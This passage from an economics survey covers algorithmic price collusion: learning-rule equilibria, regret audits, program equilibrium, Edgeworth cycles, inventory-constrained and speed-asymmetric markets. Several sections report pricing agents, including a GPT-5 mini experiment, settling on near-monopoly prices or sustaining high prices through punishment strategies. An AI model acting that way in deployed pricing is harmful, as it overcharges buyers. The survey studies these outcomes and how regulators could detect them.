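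Wang and Wu's main theorem describes what happens as $\xi$ goes to zero, so that exploration and testing errors both become extremely rare. Firms soon abandon beliefs that are wrong. The states that last are those in which every firm is roughly right about its rivals and responds almost optimally, which makes them approximate Nash equilibria of the repeated game. Among those, the firm with the lowest $f(V)$ is the likeliest to explore and upset the arrangement. The process therefore spends nearly all its time in the states that make this lowest value as high as possible:

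$$\max_{\text{consistent states}} \; \min_i \, f_i(V_i)$$

If every firm has the same $f$, learning selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off firm, and the formula does not include buyers. A designer can also favor one firm by giving it an $f$ with lower values, which makes that firm more restless and shifts the selection towards equilibria that pay it more.

### When every stable outcome beats Nash

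Wang and Wu then apply the theorem to repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price adjusts. They prove that every outcome that survives in the long run beats the Nash benchmark if all of the following hold:

- some combination of outputs gives every firm strictly more profit than the one-shot equilibrium does;
- firms remember enough past rounds and are patient enough;
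- the public signal of each firm's output is accurate enough;
- all firms use the same exploration function, and the designer has chosen suitable settings for the rest of the learning rule.

The proof constructs an equilibrium that is better for the firms than repeated Nash play. Firms produce the cooperative outputs until a signal shows that someone has deviated, then play the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds before cooperating again. The punishment has to last long enough for the lost profit to outweigh the gain from deviating. In the two-seller market, one round would be enough to protect the monopoly price if $\delta$ is above 0.65, because undercutting gains 0.074 and a round at the Nash price costs 0.115. Once such an equilibrium exists, repeated Nash play cannot be the best one for the worst-off firm, so learning does not select it.

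Longer memory never lowers the selected value, as the firms estimate it, because a firm that remembers five rounds can still play any strategy that needs only four. If the firms have identical costs and splitting output equally maximises joint profit, their profits can get arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

An outcome "beats Nash" on this paper's index, scoring above zero, when the worst-off firm earns more than the *lowest* one-shot Nash profit of any firm. Suppose one firm would earn 10 and the other 2 in the one-shot equilibrium. An outcome that gives them 3 each would score above zero, even though total profit has halved. This cannot happen with identical firms. The Nash benchmark also assumes that firms compete in quantities, which gives a price of 1.802 in the two-seller market, instead of 1.473 when they compete in prices.

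The theorem is also far from describing real pricing software. Wang and Wu acknowledge that firms need a model of the game and must coordinate their epochs and restarts, and that the number of histories to track grows quickly with memory. Two firms with 15 possible outputs each and a perfect memory of three rounds have more than 11 million histories to plan for. The selection is also sharpest when firms explore least often, but that is when they take longest to move from one equilibrium to another.

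Other learning rules lead to other outcomes. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) recounts a 2024 result by Arthur Dolgopolov about Q-learning programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects. If the programs explore by occasionally picking an action at random, and do so ever more rarely, the only outcome that survives is mutual defection, which corresponds to the Nash price.

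If an analyst uses the selected equilibrium as the benchmark, the benchmark for belief-testing firms differs from the one for Q-learners. For belief-testing firms, it may be near-monopoly prices, in which case buyers who pay those prices have by definition lost nothing. Results like Wang and Wu's are more useful for predicting which algorithms will hurt buyers, but that harm has to be measured against a benchmark chosen some other way.

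### When firms choose algorithms instead of prices

A firm that uses pricing software makes one decision, which program to run, and the program then sets thousands of prices. For the firm, choosing a program is a one-shot game with its own Nash equilibrium. Researchers have computed that equilibrium in several versions of the game, and they disagree about whether it is competitive.

Carissimo and colleagues let two designers each choose three settings of a Q-learning program: how fast it learns, how often it tries a random price, and how much it values future profit. Ten values for each setting give 1,000 programs and a million pairs, and they simulated every pair 40 times. In the game's only equilibrium, both designers choose the same fairly short-sighted program, which tries random prices 28% of the time. The resulting prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. More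 collusive results, such as those of Calvano and colleagues, require settings that are not best replies to each other. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the designers must have coordinated those settings, which they call orchestration and regard as explicit collusion.

Conjeaud reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his game, firms choose only how often their Q-learning programs explore, and the programs have no memory of past prices. He proves that in *every* equilibrium both firms earn more than their one-shot Nash profit.

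Luo and colleagues study a version in which firms choose what kind of pre-trained program to deploy and how quickly it adapts to its opponent. When both sellers have a cost of 1, Q-learning programs have one equilibrium with a collusion index of about 0.7 and another with about 0.5. When one seller's cost is 0.8 and the other's is 1, collusion does not last, because the seller with the lower cost gains too much from undercutting.

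| Study | What each firm chooses | Prices available | Profits that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carissimo and colleagues | Three learning settings | Whole numbers from 0 to 6, with a cost of 0 | All 40,000 rounds, including early learning |
| Conjeaud | How often to explore | From the Nash price to the monopoly price | Only the long-run average |
| Luo and colleagues | Type of trained program and speed of adaptation | From one step below Nash to the monopoly price | 10,000 rounds, after free training |

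Conjeaud's proof depends heavily on the list of allowed prices. Suppose one program never explores and the other does. The first eventually settles permanently on the lowest price, 1.473. The second also learns to charge 1.473 but keeps trying other prices, all of which are higher. When it tries 1.70, it earns only 0.185, while the program that stays at 1.473 earns 0.310. A firm can therefore always earn more than the Nash profit of 0.223 by choosing not to explore, so no equilibrium can give it less. If the list also included 1.20, an experiment at that price would cut the other seller's profit to 0.115, and the guarantee could disappear. Carissimo and colleagues allow prices down to cost.

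The outcome also depends on whether the profit a firm loses while learning is counted. In Conjeaud's game, millions of rounds of bad prices don't count against a program as long as it does well in the end. Carissimo and colleagues count every round, which penalises slow learners. When they recalculated profits using only what the programs had learned by the end, the equilibrium moved to programs that explore 44% of the time and value future profit almost as highly as present profit. They consider that calculation misleading, since real firms can't explore for free. Luo and colleagues leave out the cost of training but count the cost of adapting to a new opponent. Their 10,000 rounds are about three months of price changes at one every 15 minutes.

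The games also differ in their products. Carissimo and colleagues use identical goods, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market, whereas in the other two games an undercut seller keeps some of its customers. Nobody has yet changed these assumptions one at a time across all three games, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the disagreement.

Even Conjeaud's equilibria are less collusive than they could be. In his simulations of the two-seller market, one equilibrium has both programs exploring more than would maximise their joint profit. His simulations of the prisoner's dilemma suggest that this happens because a program that explores more discovers sooner that defecting is profitable, and exploits its rival until the rival discovers it too. If a program explores too much, cooperation stops altogether.

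Luo and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-5 mini, in markets with four possible prices and 50 rounds. Two of the six strategies they compared were equilibria, and both earned close to the monopoly profit. In both, the agents had been shown a history of play against a cooperative opponent, whereas agents shown no history mostly charged the competitive price. "Equilibrium" here means only that an agent would not have earned more by switching to one of the other five strategies.

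If we treat the choice of program as the one-shot game, its equilibrium could replace 1.473 as the benchmark. Carissimo and colleagues lean toward this view, since they would not call two designers collusive if each has chosen the best reply to the other. That is a reasonable test of whether the designers coordinated, but a poor measure of what buyers lost, because in Conjeaud's game the benchmark would already include some of the increase in the sellers' profits. Hartline's rule avoids this problem by using the game that the sellers repeat, which is still the pricing round.

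### Programs that read each other's code

Repetition lets each seller respond to what the other does. Programs that can read each other's code can do this in a single round. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program instead of an action, each program receives the other's code as input, and both then act once. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

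In the two-seller market, suppose both sellers submit this program:

> If the other program's code is identical to this code, charge 1.925. Otherwise, charge 1.473.

The two programs match, so both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and earn 0.337. A seller that submits any other program faces a rival charging 1.473 and can earn at most 0.223. Neither seller can undercut a rival charging 1.925, because a program that undercuts has different code, and the rival's program responds to that code before any price is set. Sustaining the monopoly price doesn't require future rounds, so the discount factor does not matter.

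Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support much the same range of outcomes in one round as repeated play does under the folk theorem, again including prices below the one-shot level. If the program charges 1.20 when it faces an identical program and 1.00 when it faces any other, a seller that submits a different program earns at most 0.069 instead of 0.098.

Comparing code character by character is fragile, since one extra space in either program would end the cooperation. The method also requires each seller to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and watched for retaliation. Where those conditions hold, that test would reveal nothing, because there is no next round in which to retaliate and the threat is visible only in the code.

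The term "one-shot Nash equilibrium" also becomes ambiguous when sellers can see each other's code. A price of 1.925 then fits the term, because the market opens once and neither seller can gain by changing its program. To use 1.473 as the benchmark, an analyst has to specify the equilibrium of a game in which sellers choose prices without seeing each other's code.

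## Measuring each agent against its own best response

The benchmarks so far require an analyst to work out what both sellers would have charged in some other outcome. A less demanding approach is to measure each seller's regret separately, meaning how much more it could have earned given the demand it actually faced. *Colosseum* measured regret for teams of agents.

If both sellers charge 1.70 in every round, each earns about 0.017 less per round than it would by charging its best reply of 1.571. Buyers lose 0.207 compared with the Nash price.

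### Two kinds of regret

Prices usually vary from round to round, so the definition has to specify which alternatives count. Let $p_t$ be the price the seller charged in round $t$, and let $u_t(p)$ be the profit it would have made by charging $p$ instead, with the buyers and the rival's price unchanged. External regret compares the seller's record over $T$ rounds with the best single price:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{p}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(p) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

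Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule such as "charge 1.571 whenever you charged 1.70, and leave your other prices unchanged". Replacing every price with a single fixed price is also such a rule, so calibrated regret is always at least as large as regret against the best fixed price.

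The difference between external and calibrated regret matters when a seller knows something about its customers. In an example from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The first seller can tell when both values are below 0.5. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. This earns it 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would have earned more than 0.177, so it has no external regret. But lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price would have earned 0.191, so it does have calibrated regret.

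Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the two measures also lead to different equilibria. Both equilibria can be described using a hypothetical mediator who picks a round at random from the record and privately tells each seller the price it charged in that round. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, the record approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller gains by departing from the price it has just heard. If only external regret shrinks to zero, the record approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no seller gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and always charge one price. This weaker condition allows more outcomes, some of which are worse for buyers.

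In the two-seller market, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash price. If neither seller ever charges more than 1.70, neither has a reason to charge more than 1.571, and repeating the argument brings the limit down to 1.473. The same reasoning rules out lower prices. So if neither seller has calibrated regret, buyers have lost nothing relative to the one-shot Nash benchmark.

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which the record of play never approaches a Nash equilibrium, even though one side has no calibrated regret. The algorithms unavoidably generate information that is useful to the players. Hartline, Wang and Zhang take this as evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the competitive standard for algorithmic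 markets in general, and against laws that would ban every implicit exchange of information between algorithms.

Both kinds of regret hold the rival's price fixed. If the rival would have punished a price cut, a seller that stays at 1.70 may be maximising its long-run profit, yet its regret is still 0.017. An alternative measure, policy regret, accounts for the rival's reaction and would be zero for such a seller. Hartline, Long and Zhang reject it because they want to discourage that kind of pricing.

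### Why small regret can go with large harm

Regret is a poor measure of how much buyers lose. The table compares the two when both sellers charge the same price.

| Price both charge | Regret per seller | Buyers' loss against Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 1.550 | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| 1.700 | 0.017 | 0.207 |
| 1.925 | 0.074 | 0.388 |

Near a seller's best price, its profit curve is almost flat, so a slightly wrong price lowers its profit very little. Regret grows roughly with the square of the distance from the Nash price, while the buyers' loss grows roughly in proportion to that distance. Halving the distance therefore cuts regret by about three quarters but the buyers' loss by only about half.

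The ratio also depends on how similar the products are. If they were identical and worth 2 to every buyer, two sellers charging 1.70 would split the market and earn 0.35 each. Either could nearly double its profit by undercutting slightly, so regret would be 0.35, and buyers would pay 0.70 more than at the Nash price of 1.00. A regret of 0.02 might therefore be trivial in one market but indicate serious overcharging in another.

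### High prices without threats

If one seller has no regret and the other does, prices can stay far above the Nash level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in a simple market. Two sellers with no costs offer identical goods. In every round, a buyer buys one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero.

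One seller, the learner, runs a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that its external regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the rival does. A common example is exponential weights, which chooses prices at random but favours those that would have earned the most so far. The other seller draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round, so it never reacts and cannot threaten anyone.

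Suppose the rival's fixed price distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. A learner that charges $p$ sells whenever the rival's draw is above $p$, so it earns $p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest at $p = 0.50$, where the learner settles and earns 0.25. The rival sells whenever its draw is below 0.50 and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

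The rival can do better with a distribution that keeps low prices rare. Let the probability that its price is above $p$ be $1/(ep)$ for prices between $1/e \approx 0.37$ and 1. The learner then earns $1/e$ at every price in that range, and a tiny adjustment near the top is enough to make it charge almost 1. Each seller earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically for up to 200 price levels. They proved a much weaker guarantee, a profit of only about 0.01 a round for a rival that sets its prices uniformly at random.

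Their main theorem does not require the rival to choose its distribution well. It applies if

- the learner's algorithm is a no-regret algorithm;
- the rival earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, whatever method it uses;
- total demand is fixed, and all or nearly all of it goes to the cheaper seller;
- there are at least 20 price levels and enough rounds for the learner's regret to become negligible.

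Both sellers then earn a fraction of the monopoly profit that does not shrink as the price list gets finer. (Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call prices "supracompetitive" only if they are such a fraction of the monopoly price, which is a stricter test than exceeding the Nash price.) The learner also profits because a rival that earns $c$ a round on average must have charged at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of rounds. The learner could have charged $c/2$ throughout and made at least half of the sales in those rounds, so a no-regret learner must earn at least about $c^2/8$ a round.

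If the learner also has no calibrated regret and the rival uses its best fixed distribution, their choices of algorithm form an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither owner could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching algorithms.

The theorem doesn't cover the running example, where buyers can choose not to buy, but something similar happens there. Suppose one seller always charges 1.70 and the other learns its best reply, 1.571. Both earn more than they would at the Nash price, and buyers lose 0.143.

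### Whether to call it collusion

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a high-price equilibrium in which neither seller makes threats and each responds almost optimally to the other's algorithm. They present this as evidence against Calvano and colleagues' view that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to be wider.

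In his reply, Hartline accepts that the outcome is non-competitive but denies that it is collusion, because collusion takes at least two complicit parties and here one side is only best-responding. He adds that a definition of collusion should leave every seller some way to avoid it. Any good pricing algorithm learns the best reply to a rival that never changes its behaviour, so a definition that counted this as collusion would leave the learner no way to avoid it. He also rejects the claim that the other seller is behaving reasonably, since that seller is optimising over the whole repeated game.

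I find Hartline's position more convincing as an account of who is to blame. In the running example, the seller charging 1.571 has no regret, while the seller charging 1.70 has a regret of 0.030 because it could have earned 0.265 by charging 1.515. It would be odd to punish the first seller for its rival's decision. The position is weaker if the learner's owner chose the algorithm because it would encourage the rival to keep its price high. The equilibrium in algorithms suggests that this choice could be profitable, and the learner's prices would not reveal the motive.

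Buyers lose 0.143 whether the sellers have colluded or one of them has priced badly. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' weak definition, the outcome is collusive relative to the Nash price because both sellers gain and buyers lose. Regret also ranks the cases differently from harm. The largest regret here is 0.030, compared with 0.017 for each seller when both charge 1.70, but buyers lose less here than in that case.

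Hartline concludes from the result that a regulator may be unable to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one that picked a high price and never checked it, so rules that aim at competitive prices have to cover both.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose such a rule. Every seller that uses a pricing algorithm would have to show, from its own records, that its calibrated regret is low. For each round, the seller submits the probability its algorithm gave each possible price, the price drawn, and the quantity sold. The regulator sets a range of plausible costs, a target regret $\bar r$ and a confidence level. The regulator does not need the source code or the rivals' prices.

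Nobody observed what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the audit estimates this from the rounds in which the algorithm tried them, giving more weight to rare prices. Suppose the algorithm charges 1.571 in 2% of rounds. If 56% of potential buyers buy in one of those rounds, the estimate of demand at 1.571 for that round is 0.56/0.02 = 28. In every round with a different price, the estimate is zero. Each estimate is far off, but their average over many rounds is correct.

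The regulator then proceeds as follows.

1. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have added most to its estimated profit, and add up these gains. This gives the estimated calibrated regret for one assumed cost.
2. Repeat the calculation for every cost in the plausible range and keep the lowest result.
3. Add a margin of error, which is larger if there are few rounds or if the algorithm rarely tried some of the prices.
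4. Pass the seller if the total is at most $2\bar r$.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $\bar r$ will probably pass, and one whose regret is at least $2\bar r$ at every plausible cost will probably fail. To catch two sellers at 1.70, the regulator would need a target below about 0.0086.

The audit can require a great deal of data. Suppose the seller has a list of 15 prices up to 1.97 and charges each at least 1% of the time, and the regulator wants 95% confidence and sets a target of 0.008. By the paper's formula, the audit then needs about 2.5 trillion rounds, or some 80,000 years at one price a second. That many rounds is certain to be enough, and far fewer may be enough in practice. Even so, the audit is realistic only for markets with a huge number of transactions or for sellers whose regret is large.

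The original audit also requires the algorithm to give every price some chance in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax this by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tries. They assume that demand at an untested price is as high as at the nearest lower price the seller did test, and that everyone would buy if there is no such price. A seller that has always charged 1.70 would fail, because its records don't rule out that every potential buyer would have bought at 1.66. A seller that has always charged 1.473 would fail for the same reason. The seller has the burden of proof and has to experiment with prices to meet it.

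The 2025 paper also strengthens the case for testing calibrated regret. Many no-regret algorithms favour whichever price has the best average over the whole past, so they are slow to respond to a change. The paper constructs a market in which a rival exploits this to keep both prices above equilibrium for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers profit, and their external regret shrinks to zero. An algorithm with no calibrated regret effectively keeps a separate record for each price it has charged, which makes it much harder to exploit.

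### When the regulator does not know the costs

Choosing the cost most favourable to the seller protects efficient firms when a regulator misjudges their costs, but it also makes high prices easier to justify. In the 2025 paper's simulation, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 played a million rounds in each of 100 runs. They mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the best equilibrium for the sellers had prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

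The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. If the cutoff were 0.006, the seller would fail when the regulator knew its cost accurately and pass when the plausible range included 0.3. The seller had given the program its true cost, so this could happen without any lie. The audit produced the 0.3 figure, as the cost that best explained the prices.

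Regret in the running example is just as sensitive to the assumed cost. If each unit cost 1.258 to supply, charging 1.70 would be the best reply to a price of 1.70, so a regulator that accepts costs that high would find no regret. Even accepting costs up to 1.10 would reduce the measured regret from 0.017 to 0.007. The buyers' loss would still be 0.207, because the true cost is 1.00.

Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating costs in the particular market to narrow the range, and note that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to record the costs sellers enter. Both would help, but the regulator would then need some of the information the audit was supposed to make unnecessary.

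### High prices from learning errors

The Q-learning programs in that simulation had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished each other. They overpriced because they treated a rival that was still learning as if it were a fixed part of the environment. Hartline describes related experiments by Asker and colleagues in which programs reached competitive prices if they learned what every price would have earned, but not if they saw only the result of the price they had charged.

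Simpler software can make a similar mistake. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, leave out their rivals' prices, and charge the price the estimate suggests is most profitable. If rivals' prices have moved with its own, a firm will underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price. In the two-seller market, a seller at 1.70 that raises its price by 0.01 alone loses about 0.98% of potential buyers. If both sellers raise their prices by 0.01, each loses only 0.23%. A seller that mistakes the second figure for the first will charge too much, and if the two prices always moved together, it would make the same calculation as a single owner of both products.

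Baek and colleagues show that prices can start moving together without coordination. The firms first choose prices independently at random and then begin to optimise. If their average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the Nash price, their later prices drift in the same direction, so the error persists. When all firms start from the same average and vary their prices very little, prices stay at that average if it is between the Nash and monopoly prices. If it is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, they end up at the monopoly price. These results assume linear demand and similar firms, although simulations with other demand models also produced prices above Nash.

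Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, are less worried about "oblivious" sellers, which leave rivals' prices out of their models. Their sellers keep experimenting after they start to optimise. If the experiments stay large, oblivious sellers converge to the Nash price. If the experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere. Three simulated runs with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and in between. But a seller earns more if it includes rivals' prices in its model, so every seller has a reason to switch, and once they have all switched, prices converge to Nash. High prices from oblivious learning should therefore be temporary if firms notice this advantage, which may take a while.

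The sellers in these cases would usually fail a regret test, even though they have made no agreement or threat and may not know that their prices are too high. Baek and colleagues' firms price above their true best reply. At the monopoly price, each seller in the running example would have a regret of 0.074. When sellers gradually stop experimenting in Wu and Zeevi's market, most sellers' average regret does not shrink to zero, although a seller that has varied its price much more than the others can be an exception. Complying with the original audit would probably correct many of these errors, because it forces sellers to keep trying other prices.

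However, a seller loses some profit by experimenting, and that loss also counts as regret. If one seller stays at 1.473 and the other keeps varying its price around that level with a standard deviation of 0.10, the second loses about 0.009 in profit per round. That is more than half the regret of a seller in the pair at 1.70, so the second seller would fail a strict enough audit even though buyers have lost nothing.

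## Markets where today's price changes tomorrow's

The regret audit works only if a sale today has no effect on tomorrow's profit. Sellers with limited stock don't meet this condition, because each unit they sell today leaves one fewer to sell tomorrow.

Suppose a seller has a single unit, which cost it nothing, and two days to sell it. One buyer comes each day, and each buyer's value for the unit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On the last day, a price of $p$ earns $p(1-p)$ on average. The best price is 0.50, and the chance to sell is then worth 0.25. On the first day, the seller keeps that chance if the buyer walks away, so it maximises

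$$p(1-p) + p \times 0.25$$

and charges 0.625.

An analyst who took 0.50 as the competitive price for both days would find a 25% overcharge on the first day, even though the seller has no rival to collude with. A regret audit that counted only the first day's profit would be wrong in the same way. It would find that the seller loses 0.016 by charging 0.625, almost the same regret as each seller has at 1.70 in the running example, but over both days the seller gains 0.016.

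Pricing at cost is the wrong benchmark here too. If the seller gives the unit away on the first day, the second buyer, who values it at 0.50 on average, cannot get it. Total surplus is highest if the first buyer gets the unit only when they value it at more than 0.50. The socially optimal price is therefore 0.50 on the first day and zero on the second.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

To find a competitive benchmark for such markets, economists first list everything that still affects future profits, which they call the state. In the example, the state is the day and whether the unit is still there. A Markov strategy sets a price for each state, regardless of how the market got there. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every seller uses a Markov strategy, and no seller could gain by changing its own strategy, starting from any state, including states the market never reaches.

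If $x$ is today's state and $x'$ tomorrow's, seller $i$ chooses its price to achieve

$$V_i(x) = \max_{p_i}\; \big\{\pi_i(p_i, p_j(x), x) + \delta\, \mathrm{E}[V_i(x')]\big\}$$

where $\pi_i$ is today's profit, $p_j(x)$ is the price the rival's strategy sets, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $V_i$ is the value of being in a state. In the two-day example, the value of still having the unit on the last day is 0.25.

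If nothing carries over between rounds and sellers set prices simultaneously, today's price does not affect the second term, so each seller maximises only today's profit. The two sellers in the running example would charge 1.473 in every round, however patient they were. Sellers cannot use the threats behind the folk theorem, because the state excludes past prices that no longer affect anyone's profit. Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore the natural extension of the one-shot Nash benchmark to markets that change over time.

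### Sellers that take turns

The benchmark is less useful if sellers take turns setting prices. When a seller chooses its price, it knows its rival's current price will stay in force for a while, so that price is part of the state and the seller may respond to it.

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) analyses two sellers of identical goods who take turns setting prices. In its example, production costs nothing, demand at price $p$ is $1-p$, and the sellers can charge 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The monopoly price is 1/2. If the sellers are patient enough, at least two very different pricing patterns are Markov perfect equilibria.

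In one, both charge 0.50 indefinitely. A seller that undercuts to 1/3 earns 0.222 in that period instead of 0.125. Its rival then cuts its price to 1/6, and the first seller earns nothing for two periods while it brings the price back up. Over the three periods it earns 0.222, when it would have earned 0.375 by staying at 0.50.

In the other equilibrium, the sellers undercut each other one step at a time until the price reaches zero. Each would like the other to raise its price first, so each waits a random time. Eventually one raises its price to 5/6, and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. Noel (2004, *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*) searched for equilibria by computer and found such cycles in many other settings, including some with three sellers, differentiated products or capacity limits.

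If the allowed prices are spaced closely enough and sellers are patient enough, any steady price that earns at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit (or two thirds, if it is above the monopoly price) can be an equilibrium. With this demand, those prices range from about 0.17 to 0.79. Maskin and Tirole suggest keeping only the equilibria that would survive if sellers could renegotiate after a price cut. The only symmetric equilibrium that survives is the steady monopoly price, so an analyst who used this criterion to choose the benchmark would conclude that buyers paying the monopoly price had lost nothing.

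Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion: Q-Learning Under Sequential Pricing*, put learning programs into this market. Each program saw only its rival's current price. The discount factor was 0.95, and the programs gradually stopped experimenting over 500,000 periods. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with a steady price and profits above Klein's competitive benchmark. In 241 of those, the programs settled on the monopoly price. When Klein forced one program in those 241 runs to cut its price, a short price war followed and the program lost money overall.

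Klein used a price cycle as his competitive benchmark instead of price at cost, because patient sellers who take turns would not keep their prices at cost. His cycle approximates the most competitive one that Maskin and Tirole found. The sellers lower their prices in steps from 2/3 to zero, and the first to see a price of zero raises its own back to 2/3. Each earns 0.061 per period on average, about half its share of the monopoly profit.

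How much buyers lose depends heavily on the benchmark. If the price stays at 0.50, they lose 0.375 per period compared with price at cost, 0.214 compared with Klein's cycle, and nothing compared with the steady equilibrium at 0.50. The cycle is still a rather low benchmark for collusion, because two sellers who always charge 1/6, the lowest price above cost, earn 0.069 each, more than they would in the cycle.

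With 25 prices, hardly any runs ended in an equilibrium. Prices cycled instead, and the same program always took the loss from raising the price while its rival benefited. The programs could not learn the random waiting that Maskin and Tirole's cycle requires. Average profits were still above the benchmark. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* adds uncertainty to Klein's market and finds that steady prices and cycles both persist if the uncertainty is modest, but price wars replace them if it is large.

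Carissimo and colleagues object that experiments like this usually give both programs identical settings, which they consider highly unrealistic. Klein reports similar results when the two programs learn at different rates. Den Boer and colleagues' objection about learning time also applies to Klein's 500,000 periods.

### Limited stock

Assad and colleagues note that airlines and hotels have relied on pricing algorithms since at least the 1980s. An empty seat is worth nothing after departure, and a seat sold early cannot be sold to a late traveller who might pay more. The competitive fare can therefore change from day to day without coordination, so a benchmark has to cover the whole path of prices up to departure.

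*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) computes such a benchmark for a market with the same costs and demand as the running example. There are 20 rounds with 1,000 potential buyers in each, and each seller starts with 8,800 units, or 440 per round. At the Nash price for a market without stock limits, each seller would sell about 471 units per round and run out in the nineteenth. The paper finds the equilibrium by letting each seller choose all 20 prices in advance, subject to its stock. Without discounting, the equilibrium price is 1.693 in every round. If sellers discount the future, the competitive price starts lower and ends higher.

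The stock limit has the same effect on the price as an extra cost of about 0.25 per unit. Buyers who pay 1.70 have now lost only 0.006, compared with 0.207 when stock was unlimited. (By the demand formula, each seller would just sell out at a slightly lower price, 1.675, which would make the loss 0.022. Either way it is small.)

Friedrich and colleagues then trained pairs of sellers using two common deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN. In both cases, prices fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final collusion index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. The researchers note that these values are lower than in earlier experiments and conclude that collusion is harder in this market.

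Part of the difference comes from the benchmark. Two sellers who competed perfectly at 1.693 would score 0.69 on an index that ignored the stock limit. On that index, the PPO sellers would score a little over 0.8, close to the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found without stock limits. This conversion is rough because the two papers average the sellers' scores differently. Either the sellers colluded less, or they ended up with similar profits in a market where competition is already profitable.

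In theory, sellers who know which round is last should not collude at all. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so both sellers compete in it. They then have nothing to lose by competing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The DQN sellers' prices instead rose during the 20 rounds and fell only just before the end, so an analyst who looked at a single round could easily misjudge the whole game.

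The reason prices stayed up is less clear. When the experimenters forced one DQN seller to cut its price, that seller broke even over the 20 rounds and its rival lost 0.2%. Friedrich and colleagues describe the sellers' strategies as relying on rewards and punishments, but the punishment was a weak deterrent because the seller that cut its price lost nothing. By contrast, the seller that cut its price in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues lost about 3%.

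A benchmark that takes stock as given can also hide collusion over stock. If each seller has only 365 units per round, the competitive price rises to the monopoly price of 1.925. Two sellers could agree to order that little and then price independently, and the analyst would find no overcharge. Sellers who chose their stocks independently would each order about 408 units per round, which gives the price of 1.802 found earlier for competition in quantities. Compared with that outcome, buyers lose 0.095. The analyst therefore has to ask why stock was short, as when landlords leave apartments empty.

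### Unequal speeds

Prices can also rise above the simultaneous Nash level because one seller reprices faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs were not the main reason for these differences, although differences in the retailers' customers might be part of it.

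In their model, the fast seller simply charges its best reply to whatever the slow seller has set. The slow seller knows this, so it chooses its price $p_1$ to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_1(p_1, p_2) + \alpha\,\pi_1(p_1, R_2(p_1))$$

where $R_2(p_1)$ is the fast seller's best reply and $\alpha$ is the weight on the time after the fast seller has responded. If $\alpha$ is zero, the sellers are in effect pricing simultaneously. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the slow seller knows that any price cut will bring a lower price from its rival almost at once, so cutting wins few customers.

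In the two-seller market with $\alpha$ equal to 1, the slow seller charges 1.64 and the fast one 1.54. The slow seller's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.237 and the fast seller's to 0.295. Buyers lose 0.106 compared with the simultaneous Nash price. The fast seller has no regret and never punishes its rival. The slow seller has a regret of 0.016 if an auditor holds its rival's price fixed, but that price would not stay fixed.

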